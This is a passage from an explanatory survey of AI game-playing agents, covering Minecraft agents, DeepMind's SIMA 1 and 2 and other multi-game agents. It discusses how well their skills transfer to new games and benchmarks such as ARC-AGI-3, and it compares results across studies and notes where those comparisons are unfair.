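The agents also had human help during the test. They worked through a hand-written list of subtasks, beginning with 10 logs and 20 planks. An agent that started from the world model but trained and played without subtask instructions made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% when it had the instructions. Dividing up the task evidently mattered at least as much as the practice. Hafner and colleagues leave it to future work to have an agent find such subgoals itself.

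Dreamer 4's developers also report that it used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that VPT's developers first collected, but they filtered out most of it and trained on about 70,000 hours, which makes the ratio closer to 28.

With recorded actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of footage, the world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with actions for all of them. In another test, the model saw actions only from the Overworld, where players start, and footage without actions from the game's two other dimensions, the Nether and the End. Its predictions in those two dimensions still achieved over three quarters of the gain that full action data gave. This is good evidence that a model can learn what the controls do in one place and apply it in another that looks quite different, though both belong to the same game.

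### Language models that write programs

Agents can also learn from what people have written about Minecraft. MineDojo, a 2022 project, combined a large set of Minecraft tasks with videos, wiki pages and forum discussions about the game. Its most ambitious task was to kill the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game, starting in a new world with no equipment. MineDojo's tasks later served as a test for SIMA 2.

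*Voyager* (2023) introduced an agent that gets its knowledge of the game from a language model and doesn't use reinforcement learning. As *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains, one part of the system chooses the next task based on the agent's surroundings and inventory, and another writes a program to carry it out. A critic then checks the result, and if the program failed, the system tries again using the critic's feedback and any error messages. Programs that work go into a skill library for later programs to use. Voyager therefore improves by accumulating code, and it can take its library into a new world.

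Voyager's programs control the player through Mineflayer, a scripting library for Minecraft. One command can mine a chosen material anywhere within 32 metres, and another can explore until the player finds a resource. The agent receives descriptions of its surroundings instead of images. It never has to learn to hold down a button, turn towards a block or recognise iron ore. Hafner and colleagues judged that Voyager gets about as far through the game's items as DreamerV3, but the two agents solve very different problems.

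By 2026, agents of this kind had progressed from collecting diamonds to killing the Ender Dragon, which Clune had named in Scientific American (2025) as an even bigger target. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general-purpose coding agent one short paragraph of instructions about the game and the standard Mineflayer library. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having written 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

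Some of the play was impressive. To find the underground fortress that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes from different places. The eyes fly towards the fortress, so the agent calculated where their paths crossed and came within 43 metres of the right room. Another agent worked around a fault in how Mineflayer crafts items and warned the others. All four agents used the workaround, which appears in 655 of their programs.

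The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours. The agents did not point out until about 21 hours into the run that crystals on nearby towers kept healing the dragon, which beginner's guides explain. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training, so part of the agents' difficulty was using that knowledge at the right moment. They also describe only one run, on Easy difficulty.

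Two hobby projects reported killing the dragon at around the same time. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty, with 37 tools built for Minecraft. The other played on Peaceful difficulty in a fixed world chosen for fast completion. The Gemini agents stand out for how little Minecraft-specific help they received, while the Claude agent won alone and on a harder setting.

Mineflayer also reports which blocks lie behind solid rock, so a program can find diamond ore that a person would have to dig for. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. Researchers are still working on that problem. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), which is part of this work, notes that agents trained on many games at once often lose precision and become unreliable on long tasks.

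### Which results are comparable

| System | Human data | Interface | Changes and help | Practice in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | None | Small image and item counts; 25 actions | Fast block breaking, one-step crafting, reward for each item | 1,400 hours per agent | Diamond in 0.4% of episodes of up to 30 minutes |
| VPT, random weights | None | Image; keyboard and mouse | Reward for each item | Reinforcement learning on the same task as the row below | Almost no reward |
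| VPT, pretrained | 70,000 hours of video, labelled using 1,962 hours of recordings | Image; keyboard and mouse | Reward for each item | 194,000 hours | Diamond in almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of recordings | Image; keyboard and mouse | Hand-written list of subtasks | None | Diamond in 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |
| Voyager | Language model's training data | Programs and text | High-level commands | No training of weights | About as far as DreamerV3 |
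| Gemini 4 Argon team | Language model's training data | Programs and text | Route planning, view through rock, Easy difficulty | One run | Diamonds within two hours, dragon in 27 hours |

Only comparisons within a single project are fair. VPT's agents attempted the same task from different starting weights, so human data explains the difference in their results. Dreamer 4 used the same recordings, controls and subtasks as the agents that only copied players.

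Comparing DreamerV3 with the pretrained VPT agent is much less informative. VPT's success rate was about 50 times as high, but it also practised for about 140 times as long. However, it had harder controls and a third of the time to find a diamond. There is no sensible way to adjust for all of this. The similar diamond rates of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 don't mean much either, since DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game and Dreamer 4 never practised in the game.

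Agents trained without human data found diamonds in DreamerV3, where blocks broke quickly and every new item earned a point, but an agent trained without it failed in VPT, where the first reward depended on 60 identical actions in a row. Some of what VPT learned from video was therefore probably how to use a mouse and keyboard, a skill that DreamerV3's simpler controls made unnecessary. VPT's trouble with smelting suggests that the video also taught it about the game itself. Training DreamerV3 with the ordinary controls, or VPT from random weights with the simpler ones, would help to show how much each kind of knowledge mattered.

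### What a diamond leaves untested

Every episode takes place in a new world, so an agent has to find trees, cross lakes and search caves it hasn't seen before. Minecraft is a harder test of long-term behaviour than most XLand games, but a narrower test of generality, because the goal is always the same. DreamerV3's agents pursue only their 12 items, and Baker and colleagues write that they couldn't ask their main models to do a particular task. An agent trained to get a diamond would have to be trained again to build a house.

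These algorithms are more general than the agents they produce. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots, with the same settings, which saves researchers a lot of tuning. But like AlphaZero, it produced a specialist agent for each task, so the Minecraft agent did not benefit from training on Atari.

Minecraft's recipes never change either, so an agent that has learned to make an iron pickaxe from three ingots and two sticks never has to relearn it. AdA, by contrast, had to work out hidden rules during the test. A version of Minecraft with altered recipes would show whether any of these agents could do the same. DreamerV3 would probably need more training. A language model might work out the new recipe from error messages, or it might keep trying the one it had read about.

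Even that test would use a game covered in language models' training data. Faldor and colleagues say their run doesn't show whether the agents could play a game that was new to them.

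## SIMA and other agents trained on many commercial games

Several groups now train agents on some commercial games and test them on others to find out whether the agents can play games that are new to them. Commercial games differ from one another far more than XLand's tasks do. Nearly all of the agents start from pretrained models, so their success at an unfamiliar game could come from practice in other games or from what the models had already learned from text and images.

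DeepMind's Gato (2022), an early attempt at a general-purpose agent, used one network with one set of weights to play Atari games, control a robot and produce text. It learned all of these by imitating recorded examples. In the same year, researchers trained Multi-Game Decision Transformers on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned them on five others. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats transfer to an unseen game as a separate test from playing many games with the same weights. Gato's range of skills therefore doesn't show that it could learn a new game.

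### SIMA 1: copying players in many games

With SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), Google DeepMind aimed to build an agent that could follow ordinary English instructions in any 3D world, using only the image on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. The developers assembled more than ten environments, including seven commercial games, among them No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that causes destruction.

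Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA 1 by behaviour cloning on recordings of paid players, rather than by reinforcement learning. They also trained it to predict whether it had reached its goal. Reinforcement learning would have been awkward because each running copy of a commercial game needs a graphics processor, so the team couldn't run hundreds or thousands of copies at once. The games also have no built-in reward for following an instruction such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot".

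Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Most of the agent's tasks took less than about ten seconds.

SIMA 1 also used two pretrained vision models, one trained to match details of images with text and the other to predict video. But the part that processed instructions started from random weights, so the agent's vocabulary was limited to the words in the annotations.

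An agent trained by imitation may ignore its instructions and do whatever players usually do in a similar scene. If it sees a carrot, a knife and a cutting board, it may cut the carrot whatever the user asks. SIMA 1 therefore scores each action twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

adjusted score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without it)

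Suppose the agent faces a tree and the user tells it to open the map. With the instruction, chopping the tree and opening the map both score 1, so each has a 50% probability. Without it, chopping scores 2 and opening the map scores 0. If λ is 1, the adjusted scores are 0 for chopping and 2 for opening the map, and the probability of opening the map rises to 88%.

On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, SIMA 1 succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for a version trained without instructions. The players' score is low partly because the judges failed any attempt in which the player did something irrelevant first, such as opening the wrong menu.

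### What practice in other games added

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a specialist agent on each environment alone to measure the value of playing many games. SIMA 1 beat the specialists in all seven environments tested, by 67% on average. The specialists used the same pretrained vision models, so pretraining can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that practice in one commercial game helps in another. However, SIMA 1 had learned from more recordings, so some of the gain may have come from the amount of play rather than its variety.

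The team then trained agents on all but one environment and tested each agent on the one left out. These agents could do things that are similar in most games, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a certain colour. They were worse than the specialists at skills specific to the new environment, but in a few environments they matched or beat the specialist overall.

Some of these tests weren't completely fair, because the vision models had already trained on images from the held-out game. The Goat Simulator 3 test didn't have this problem, and the agent did about as well as the specialist without training on the game. But the team had few recordings of Goat Simulator 3, so the specialist was probably weak.

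The SIMA 1 team also replaced the pretrained vision models with a network trained from scratch. The resulting agent was clearly worse overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments, whereas training on other games made a significant difference in all seven. Training on varied games therefore improved SIMA 1 at least as reliably as pretrained vision did, though the team trained each comparison agent only once.

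### SIMA 2: teaching a language model to play

SIMA 2 keeps the screen, keyboard and mouse but replaces most of SIMA 1's design with a language model. The SIMA Team describe its training in *SIMA 2*:

1. They started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's model that also understands images. A larger model would have been too slow for real-time play.
2. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing, so that it learned to write out key presses and mouse movements as text. They mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to keep it from forgetting its other skills.
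3. They added a small amount of "bridge" data. People's recordings show what they did but not what they were thinking, so the team had the larger Gemini Pro write plausible reasoning and dialogue to accompany selected recordings.
4. They trained the agent further by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

The bridge data trains SIMA 2 to reason from a user's request to the actions it should take. For example, when a user asks it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it infers that the user means the red house down the street and walks there.

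Each reinforcement learning task combines a saved point in a game, an instruction and a program that checks for success. In a commercial game, the program might check for an on-screen message that the player has collected wood. Many of the tasks came from paid players, who explored random points in the games and suggested things to do nearby. The team discarded tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit. Even at this stage, people supplied much of the curriculum, whereas XLand used a generator.

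### Familiar games and unfamiliar ones

In its ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and nearly as often as experienced players. Both agents took harder tests than those in the 2024 paper. For example, some tests required the agent to stop acting once it had finished.

The comparison with human players depends on the time limits, some as short as three seconds. The players lost time to lag and inattention, and did better without the limits. SIMA 2 was still weak at combat. To hunt a deer in the game Valheim, for example, a player has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack before the deer runs.

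Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems to play multiple games hadn't succeeded. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he describes playing in real time from images alone as "hard mode".

The more important tests of generality used Minecraft and the Viking game ASKA, which the team excluded from the game training. SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 types of Minecraft task, while SIMA 1 completed only two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders. Each type of task had 15 different starting worlds, so SIMA 2's result is not a 52% success rate. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little beyond opening the map or picking up a nearby object. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games.

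The team also tested people who had played video games before but not Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team conclude that their agent's initial performance is approaching that of a person new to the game, but they warn against reading too much into the comparison.

The comparison calls for caution because it measures people when they had the least practice. The team used only first attempts, since people picked up the controls and layout within two or three tasks. People also tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places. In Minecraft, the agent had another advantage because Gemini had learned about the game from text and images.

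SIMA 2 also played The Gunk, a story game about cleaning up a planet with a suction device. The agent read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the left mouse button. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions, so the game tested its ability to carry out unfamiliar actions more than its ability to decide what to do next.

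### Why neither play nor pretraining was enough

The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without training it on gameplay. In the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Pro model at 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Pretraining on text and images had evidently not taught these models to act in a 3D world.

SIMA 1 had learned from plenty of gameplay but had no pretrained language model, and it generalised poorly to entirely new games. For example, it had encountered campfires in its training games but struggled to find one in ASKA, where they look different. SIMA 2 noticed a possible campfire in the distance, went to check and reported that it had found one.

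Gemini may not account for all of SIMA 2's improvement over SIMA 1, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning, bridge data, a different network and a somewhat different set of games. SIMA 1 also had some pretraining, since it used pretrained vision models.

SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, Mandarin and emojis, although all its gameplay data was in English, so this ability must come from Gemini. Its success at fighting zombies in Minecraft could come from Gemini's existing knowledge of zombies, from SIMA 2's training on combat in other games, or both. Training SIMA 2's network from random weights on the same gameplay data would show how much Gemini contributed, and removing the reinforcement learning stage would show how much that stage added.

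The Dreamer 4 experiments are a better-controlled comparison, and a pretrained vision-language model did help in them. They show that pretraining helps an agent learn from recordings, but because they used only one game, they don't show whether it helps the agent play a different one.

The low scores for untrained Gemini also come only from 2025 models that had to use a keyboard and mouse in fast-moving games. The Gemini 4 agents that Faldor and colleagues tested in Minecraft had stone tools within six minutes and iron tools within 14, but Mineflayer handled the movements that SIMA 2 has to make itself. Language pretraining may therefore give a model a good idea of what to do in a game long before it can control a character quickly and precisely.

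*Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) extends this idea, proposing that skills learned from using ordinary software carry over to 3D environments, and describes a test in four workshop competitions. The researchers used the same agent, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, in all four, and built an application for each competition that the agent operated with a keyboard and mouse. The application returned screenshots or video, which the agent could study before choosing its next operation. This is much closer to office work than to real-time play, so it tests understanding of a scene more than quick reactions.

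Learning to play also cost SIMA 2 some of Gemini's other abilities. These are the changes from the original model's scores, as a percentage of those scores:

| Test | After learning from recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model scored 60 in mathematics, for example, SIMA 2 would score about 51. The SIMA Team call the losses modest. They are small compared with those of some other models, which could no longer hold a conversation after training only on actions, but they are large enough to matter to anyone who wants one model for both kinds of work.

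### Other mixtures of play and pretraining

Other developers have combined play and pretraining in different proportions. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on more than 1,000 games without language input. The Chinese company ByteDance built two agents on models that understand both language and images. One learned to play from a single game (*Lumine*, 2025) and the other from many (*Game-TARS*, 2025).

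| Agent | Pretrained part | Recorded play |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Vision models | More than ten environments |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini Flash-Lite | Ten environments |
| NitroGen | Image encoder | 40,000 hours, more than 1,000 games |
| Lumine | Vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B | 1,731 hours of one game, plus smaller sets for instructions and reasoning |
| Game-TARS | Vision-language model | More than 20,000 hours, many games |

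NitroGen uses videos in which the player shows a picture of a game controller on screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. Magne and colleagues trained a network to read the buttons, which it did correctly in 96% of frames. They then hid the controller from the agent so that it couldn't copy the actions from the display. Reading the buttons is a more direct way to get actions from online video than VPT's method of inferring key presses from their effects.

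NitroGen takes a single frame as input and produces the next 16 controller actions. It can't follow instructions or plan ahead. Although it takes no text input, it isn't trained from scratch, because its image encoder, SigLIP 2, was trained on images paired with text.

Magne and colleagues measured how much training on other games helped their agent learn a new one. They left one game out of training, then fine-tuned the agent on recordings of that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on the new game, with the same data and computation. Earlier training improved the success rate by an average of 10% in a dungeon game viewed from above and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. The training set contained many more games like the second than like the first.

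The benefit also depended on the task. With 30 hours of recordings from the role-playing game, earlier training improved combat by 52%, navigation by 25% and tasks specific to that game by only 5%. These are relative gains, so a success rate of 40% would rise to about 61% in combat but to 42% in the game-specific tasks. SIMA 1's results followed the same pattern. An agent that plays many games learns what those games have in common, but it still has to learn whatever is particular to a new game from that game.

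NitroGen's comparison isolates the effect of earlier training better than the one between SIMA 1 and SIMA 2, because its two networks differ only in that training. But it measures faster learning, not the ability to play a new game on the first attempt. Magne and colleagues also paused each game while the agent chose its actions, whereas SIMA's agents had to act in real time.

Lumine was trained on Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, and completed the game's five-hour opening storyline about as efficiently as people do. Without further training, it then completed 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. These tasks are far longer than SIMA 1's ten-second tasks, and the results show that an agent doesn't always need to train on many games before it can play a new one.

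But the new games have a lot in common with Genshin Impact. Wuthering Waves is also an open-world action role-playing game, and Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer. Lumine's success could come from this similarity, its pretrained language model, or both. A game such as Satisfactory, in which the player builds factories, would better test how well training on one game transfers to different ones.

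Game-TARS is a pretrained model trained further on gameplay from many games, recordings of people using other software, and a large amount of text and images, totalling more than 500 billion tokens. Its developers asked players to say what they were thinking at least three times a minute as they played, then transcribed the comments and matched them to the actions. For SIMA 2's bridge data, Gemini generated this kind of reasoning after the gameplay was recorded.

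They also dealt with a problem that affects any agent trained on recorded play. More than 90% of recorded actions simply repeat the previous one, so a network can predict most of them correctly by continuing whatever it was doing. The developers therefore gave less weight to repeated actions in training:

weight of the kth identical action in a row = (1/2)^(k − 1)

If a player holds down a button for 60 steps to chop a tree, those steps have a combined weight of just under 2 instead of 60, so the network learns more from the moments when the player starts or stops chopping.

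Game-TARS succeeded at a set of Minecraft tasks about twice as often as the previous best agent. In 3D browser games that it hadn't trained on, it performed nearly as well as people new to those games. It also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet in tests based on first-person shooters, though newer models have since replaced all three. Using basic key presses and mouse movements gave it no advantage when it trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens. The advantage appeared only with much more data, because this format let the developers combine recordings from any game or program.

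General Intuition, a company formed in 2025 out of the game-clip service Medal, is also relying on recorded play, in the form of clips that players upload. Recordings of people may become less valuable, however, because the scripted teachers of Liu and colleagues replaced them so well.

### Self-improvement in ASKA and Genie 3

SIMA 2 can also learn from its own play. One Gemini model looks at the current state of a game and proposes a task that the agent can probably do. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts and tries again. This is the closest the project comes to open-ended learning, because neither the tasks nor the rewards have to be fixed in advance.

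The team first used the loop in ASKA to see whether the agent could improve at a fixed set of tasks. At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, its average score was at least 50 on every task, and its overall average was higher than that of people who had played for several hours. It had learned, for example, to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

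Gemini then chose the tasks, concentrating on skills that would help the agent progress through the game. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it with practice. When a person then guided the improved agent through a new game, it built a shelter within an hour. Neither SIMA 1 nor the original SIMA 2 got nearly as far.

The team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also did better on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom, although it hadn't practised in such landscapes. These tasks mainly involved finding and reaching things, so they provide little evidence about crafting or combat. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026)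 have since announced a successor to Genie 3, with sound and more advanced physics, in *Genie 4*.

The SIMA Team describe the agent as learning new skills "from scratch" in a new environment. It learns them without recordings of people playing that game, but it starts with the abilities it gained from Gemini and from recordings of people playing other games.

The loop's main weakness is that Gemini both sets the tasks and grades them. If Gemini misidentified a well as a rain collector, it could set the task of finding a rain collector, give the agent a high score for walking to the well and record this as improvement. These scores aren't grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense, and an agent trained on them may also learn behaviour that looks right on video but doesn't achieve the goal.

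This problem affects the comparison with experienced players most. Gemini also graded the players' attempts, using a rubric that penalised unnecessary actions. A player who completed a task after wandering around could therefore score lower than the agent. The team had adjusted the rubric to match people's preferences, but only on a small set of recordings. The same concern applies to the gains in Genie 3.

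The shelter is better evidence because ASKA's own rules determine whether the player has the materials and has built it. The team already used panels of five people to judge some of SIMA 2's other tasks. If such a panel graded attempts from before and after self-improvement, without knowing which were which, the grades would show how much of the rise in scores was real.

### After SIMA 2

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as Google DeepMind's current game-playing agent. The company's next project uses EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003. Players trade, form alliances and fight wars, with consequences that can last for years. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game, away from real players.

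SIMA 2 remembers only a short stretch of play, which keeps it fast enough to act in real time but leaves it unready for games that require long-term planning. The SIMA Team partly overcame this limit by pairing SIMA 2 with Gemini Pro, which watched the game at a slower pace, kept written notes and sent instructions. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram, and played a guessing game in which the agent explored the world and asked the user questions. But planning a campfire takes minutes, while Moufarek and Bolton want agents that can plan over weeks, months or even years.

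They also plan to use EVE Frontier, a related game in which the rules can change and players can program some structures. An agent there would sometimes have to discover new rules by experiment, as AdA did in XLand, because Gemini's training data about the game might be out of date.

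## Whether skill from games carries over to other work

Most people who train agents in simulated worlds want the agents' skills to be useful elsewhere. Researchers have tested whether skills carry over to new tasks in a familiar game, to unfamiliar games, to physical robots, and to reasoning problems that aren't games. Success in one of these areas is weak evidence of success in the others. For example, a model that gets better at algebra by playing games may be unable to make a robot walk.

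### New tasks in a familiar game

The smallest transfer of skill is to a new task in a game the agent has already practised. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes an agent called Gamer that did this well. Its developers started with a pretrained model and trained it on about 2,400 hours of gameplay, some of it from the role-playing game Honkai: Star Rail. They then used about 1,000 hours of annotated play from that game to teach it to follow instructions, and followed this with reinforcement learning using rewards that could be verified in the game.

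Two side quests were kept out of training. After the initial gameplay training, Gamer succeeded at 34.4% of the milestones in one quest and 47.9% in the other. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded at 80.0% and 83.6%. Some of that gain may come from the instruction training between those two stages, but the agent clearly learned more than how to complete the quests it trained on.

Transfer inside one game can still be narrow. *GTAGym* (2026) describes a language model that practised 50 generated walking routes in a big-budget game environment, with this reward at the end of each attempt:

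R = S + 0.3 × (1 − S) × P − 0.1 (only if the attempt took more than 100 rounds)

S is 1 if the agent arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the share of the distance it covers. An agent that got three quarters of the way in 120 rounds would earn 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.125. Practice raised accuracy on unseen walking tasks from 54.2% to 72.9%, but accuracy across the whole benchmark rose only from 34.2% to 38.9%. If walking tasks made up a quarter of the benchmark, their improvement alone would account for the overall rise.

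More varied practice helps skills carry over to new tasks. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that agents trained on many layouts and arrangements of objects began a second set of tasks performing almost as well as they had on the first. It also reports that this diversity made it harder for agents to keep learning.

How much variety an agent needs in training seems to depend on what it can already do. The Procgen agents started with random weights and needed thousands of levels before they could play new ones well. In *Witness* (2026), the model could already complete a few levels of each game, and reinforcement learning on fixed puzzle boards produced gains that carried over to unseen boards with the same rules.

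### Unfamiliar games

Until recently, general-purpose models were bad at games they hadn't practised. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, pausing each game while the model decided what to do. The best agent completed 21.2% of the tasks, compared with 55.3% for novice human players and 77.1% for experts.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, found a wider gap between models and people. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people played each version and asked for corrections. Seven models and 106 people then played the games for two minutes each. The best model averaged 8.5 on a scale where the median person's score is 100.

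That average is a geometric mean, which very low scores pull down sharply. Scores below 1 counted as 1, so a model that matched people on half the games and made no progress on the other half would average √(100 × 1) = 10. The models failed outright on 30–40% of the games, and in most of the others they made some progress but scored well below the typical person. They did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game behaves.

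Both benchmarks tested models from late 2025 and early 2026, so their scores are out of date, but they are still useful for measuring what practice in other games adds. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the better experiments on this in *PLAYER-1*. They started with a pretrained vision-language model that could operate ordinary software and fine-tuned it on 16.4 hours of recorded human play from 172 games. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in 16 small, purpose-built games that covered aiming, combat, driving, navigation and menus. Each game calculated its own score, and the training varied colours, camera positions, layouts and control sensitivity.

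These are the results for the smaller of their two models:

| Test | After human play only | After practice in the 16 games |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft combat, success rate | 12.5% | 52.3% |
| Minecraft harvesting, success rate | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| First-person shooter maps, scaled return | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| GameWorld browser games, success rate | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The large gain was in Minecraft combat, and 5 of the 16 practice games were about combat, including duels with swords and spears. None was about finding and gathering materials, and harvesting barely improved. The agent's human recordings also included Minecraft play, so the game was not entirely new to it. The browser games are a better test of breadth, and the gain there was under three percentage points.

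Ouyang and colleagues trained agents on 2, 4, 8 or all 16 of the games while keeping the total number of episodes at 25,600, and transfer improved as the number of games increased. This is good evidence for training on varied tasks, because the agents with more games didn't get more practice. They also compared an agent that had learned from recordings of human play with one that hadn't. Over 100 training steps, the agent that had learned from recordings went from 17.7% to 51.7% success in Minecraft, while the other went from 12.7% to 16.7%. The recordings totaled only 16 hours, compared with NitroGen's 40,000, but they made reinforcement learning far more effective, even for a model that could already process language and images.

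Training on more games can produce larger gains in browser games. *Game2Player* (2026) describes a coding agent that turned 568 games from the web into training environments. A model then learned from 307 hours of play recorded by two kinds of AI player. Its average progress through GameWorld's tasks rose from 30.0% to 53.1%, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. Human novices reached 64.1%. Like Script2Play, the model learned by imitation, so the result is stronger evidence for training on many games than for learning by trial and error.

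### When practice in one game hurts another

Training on more games doesn't automatically help an agent play a new one. In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to play a few browser games by copying scripted teachers, then tested it on a game it hadn't seen. One test game was Doodle Jump, in which the player bounces upwards from platform to platform. NS-Shaft, one of the training games, also rewards steering towards platforms, but in Cubefield, another training game, the player has to steer away from blocks. An agent trained on both is taught opposite responses to shapes that look alike.

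In experiments by Yi and colleagues, models trained only on NS-Shaft succeeded at the easier Doodle Jump task in 6 of 30 attempts, and models trained only on Cubefield or Breakout never succeeded. Giving all three teachers' corrections equal weight produced 8 successes. The researchers then gave less weight to teachers whose corrections fitted the other source games badly, which produced 24 successes without using any data from Doodle Jump.

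The same method succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at GeoDash, a game about jumping over spikes, but a script that jumped at regular intervals with no input from the screen succeeded 16 times. In Doodle Jump, a blind script never succeeded, so the method's result there is much better evidence that the model had learned something about reading the screen. Across six unseen games, the benefit tended to shrink as the controls and dynamics became less like those in training.

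*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* discusses a study that suggests why. Researchers trained models in 120 configurations that varied the amount of data, the range of game worlds and the size of the network. Early in training, the models seemed to be learning the interface, which helped in almost every world. Later gains were confined to the training worlds and similar ones. Training on a wider range of worlds helped in related worlds but did little in very different ones.

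World models show a similar pattern. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) compares models trained to predict the next frame in 2 to 20 games. Training on more games made a new game easier to learn, but the models still needed training on that game. Without it, none predicted more than 3% of the new game's frames exactly. After a little training on human play in the new game, the model first trained on 2 games predicted 26.8% of frames exactly, and the model first trained on 20 games predicted 35.3%.

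Habits can carry over along with skills. *Lumine* describes how its agent, which had learned to jump in Genshin Impact, tried to do the same in Honkai: Star Rail, a game with no jumping.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation more directly. It is part of the benchmark series that François Chollet began, and it follows his advice to test systems on problems that neither they nor their developers have seen. Each game is a sequence of puzzles on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. Twenty-five games are public, and 110 are kept back for official tests and competitions (*Schema*, 2026).

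The score rewards learning quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the basic formula for one level:

score = (actions a person needed / actions the agent needed)²

The agent is scored against a person who did well on their first encounter with the game. If that person took 10 actions and the agent took 100, the agent scores 1%. If the agent took 20, it scores 25%. An agent that tries everything until something works can therefore finish a level and still score almost nothing.

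In a July 2025 preview of the benchmark, the best system scored 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning with a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A year later, the record on the full benchmark was only 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But by late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

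Part of the rise came from letting models remember their earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two changes: keeping a model's earlier reasoning available, and condensing long histories instead of dropping them. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. AdA had also needed direct access to its past experience.

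These scores are the strongest evidence that an AI system can learn unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. Like AdA, the models have to learn during the test, but AdA's test tasks came from the same generator as its training tasks. By Chollet's standard, however, prior knowledge also counts, and these models had an enormous amount. Pretraining alone isn't enough, since several smaller language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%, still scored below 10% that autumn.

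A system can score well on ARC-AGI-3 without a heavily used frontier model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won that year's competition with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline.

However, the grid games wait for the player, unlike most video games. On four other game benchmarks that *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* covers, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell 34.5 points to 17.6 when the games kept running while it thought. The score of a much smaller version of Gamer, trained for keyboard and mouse control, fell only 4.4 points to 29.5.

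### From simulators to robots

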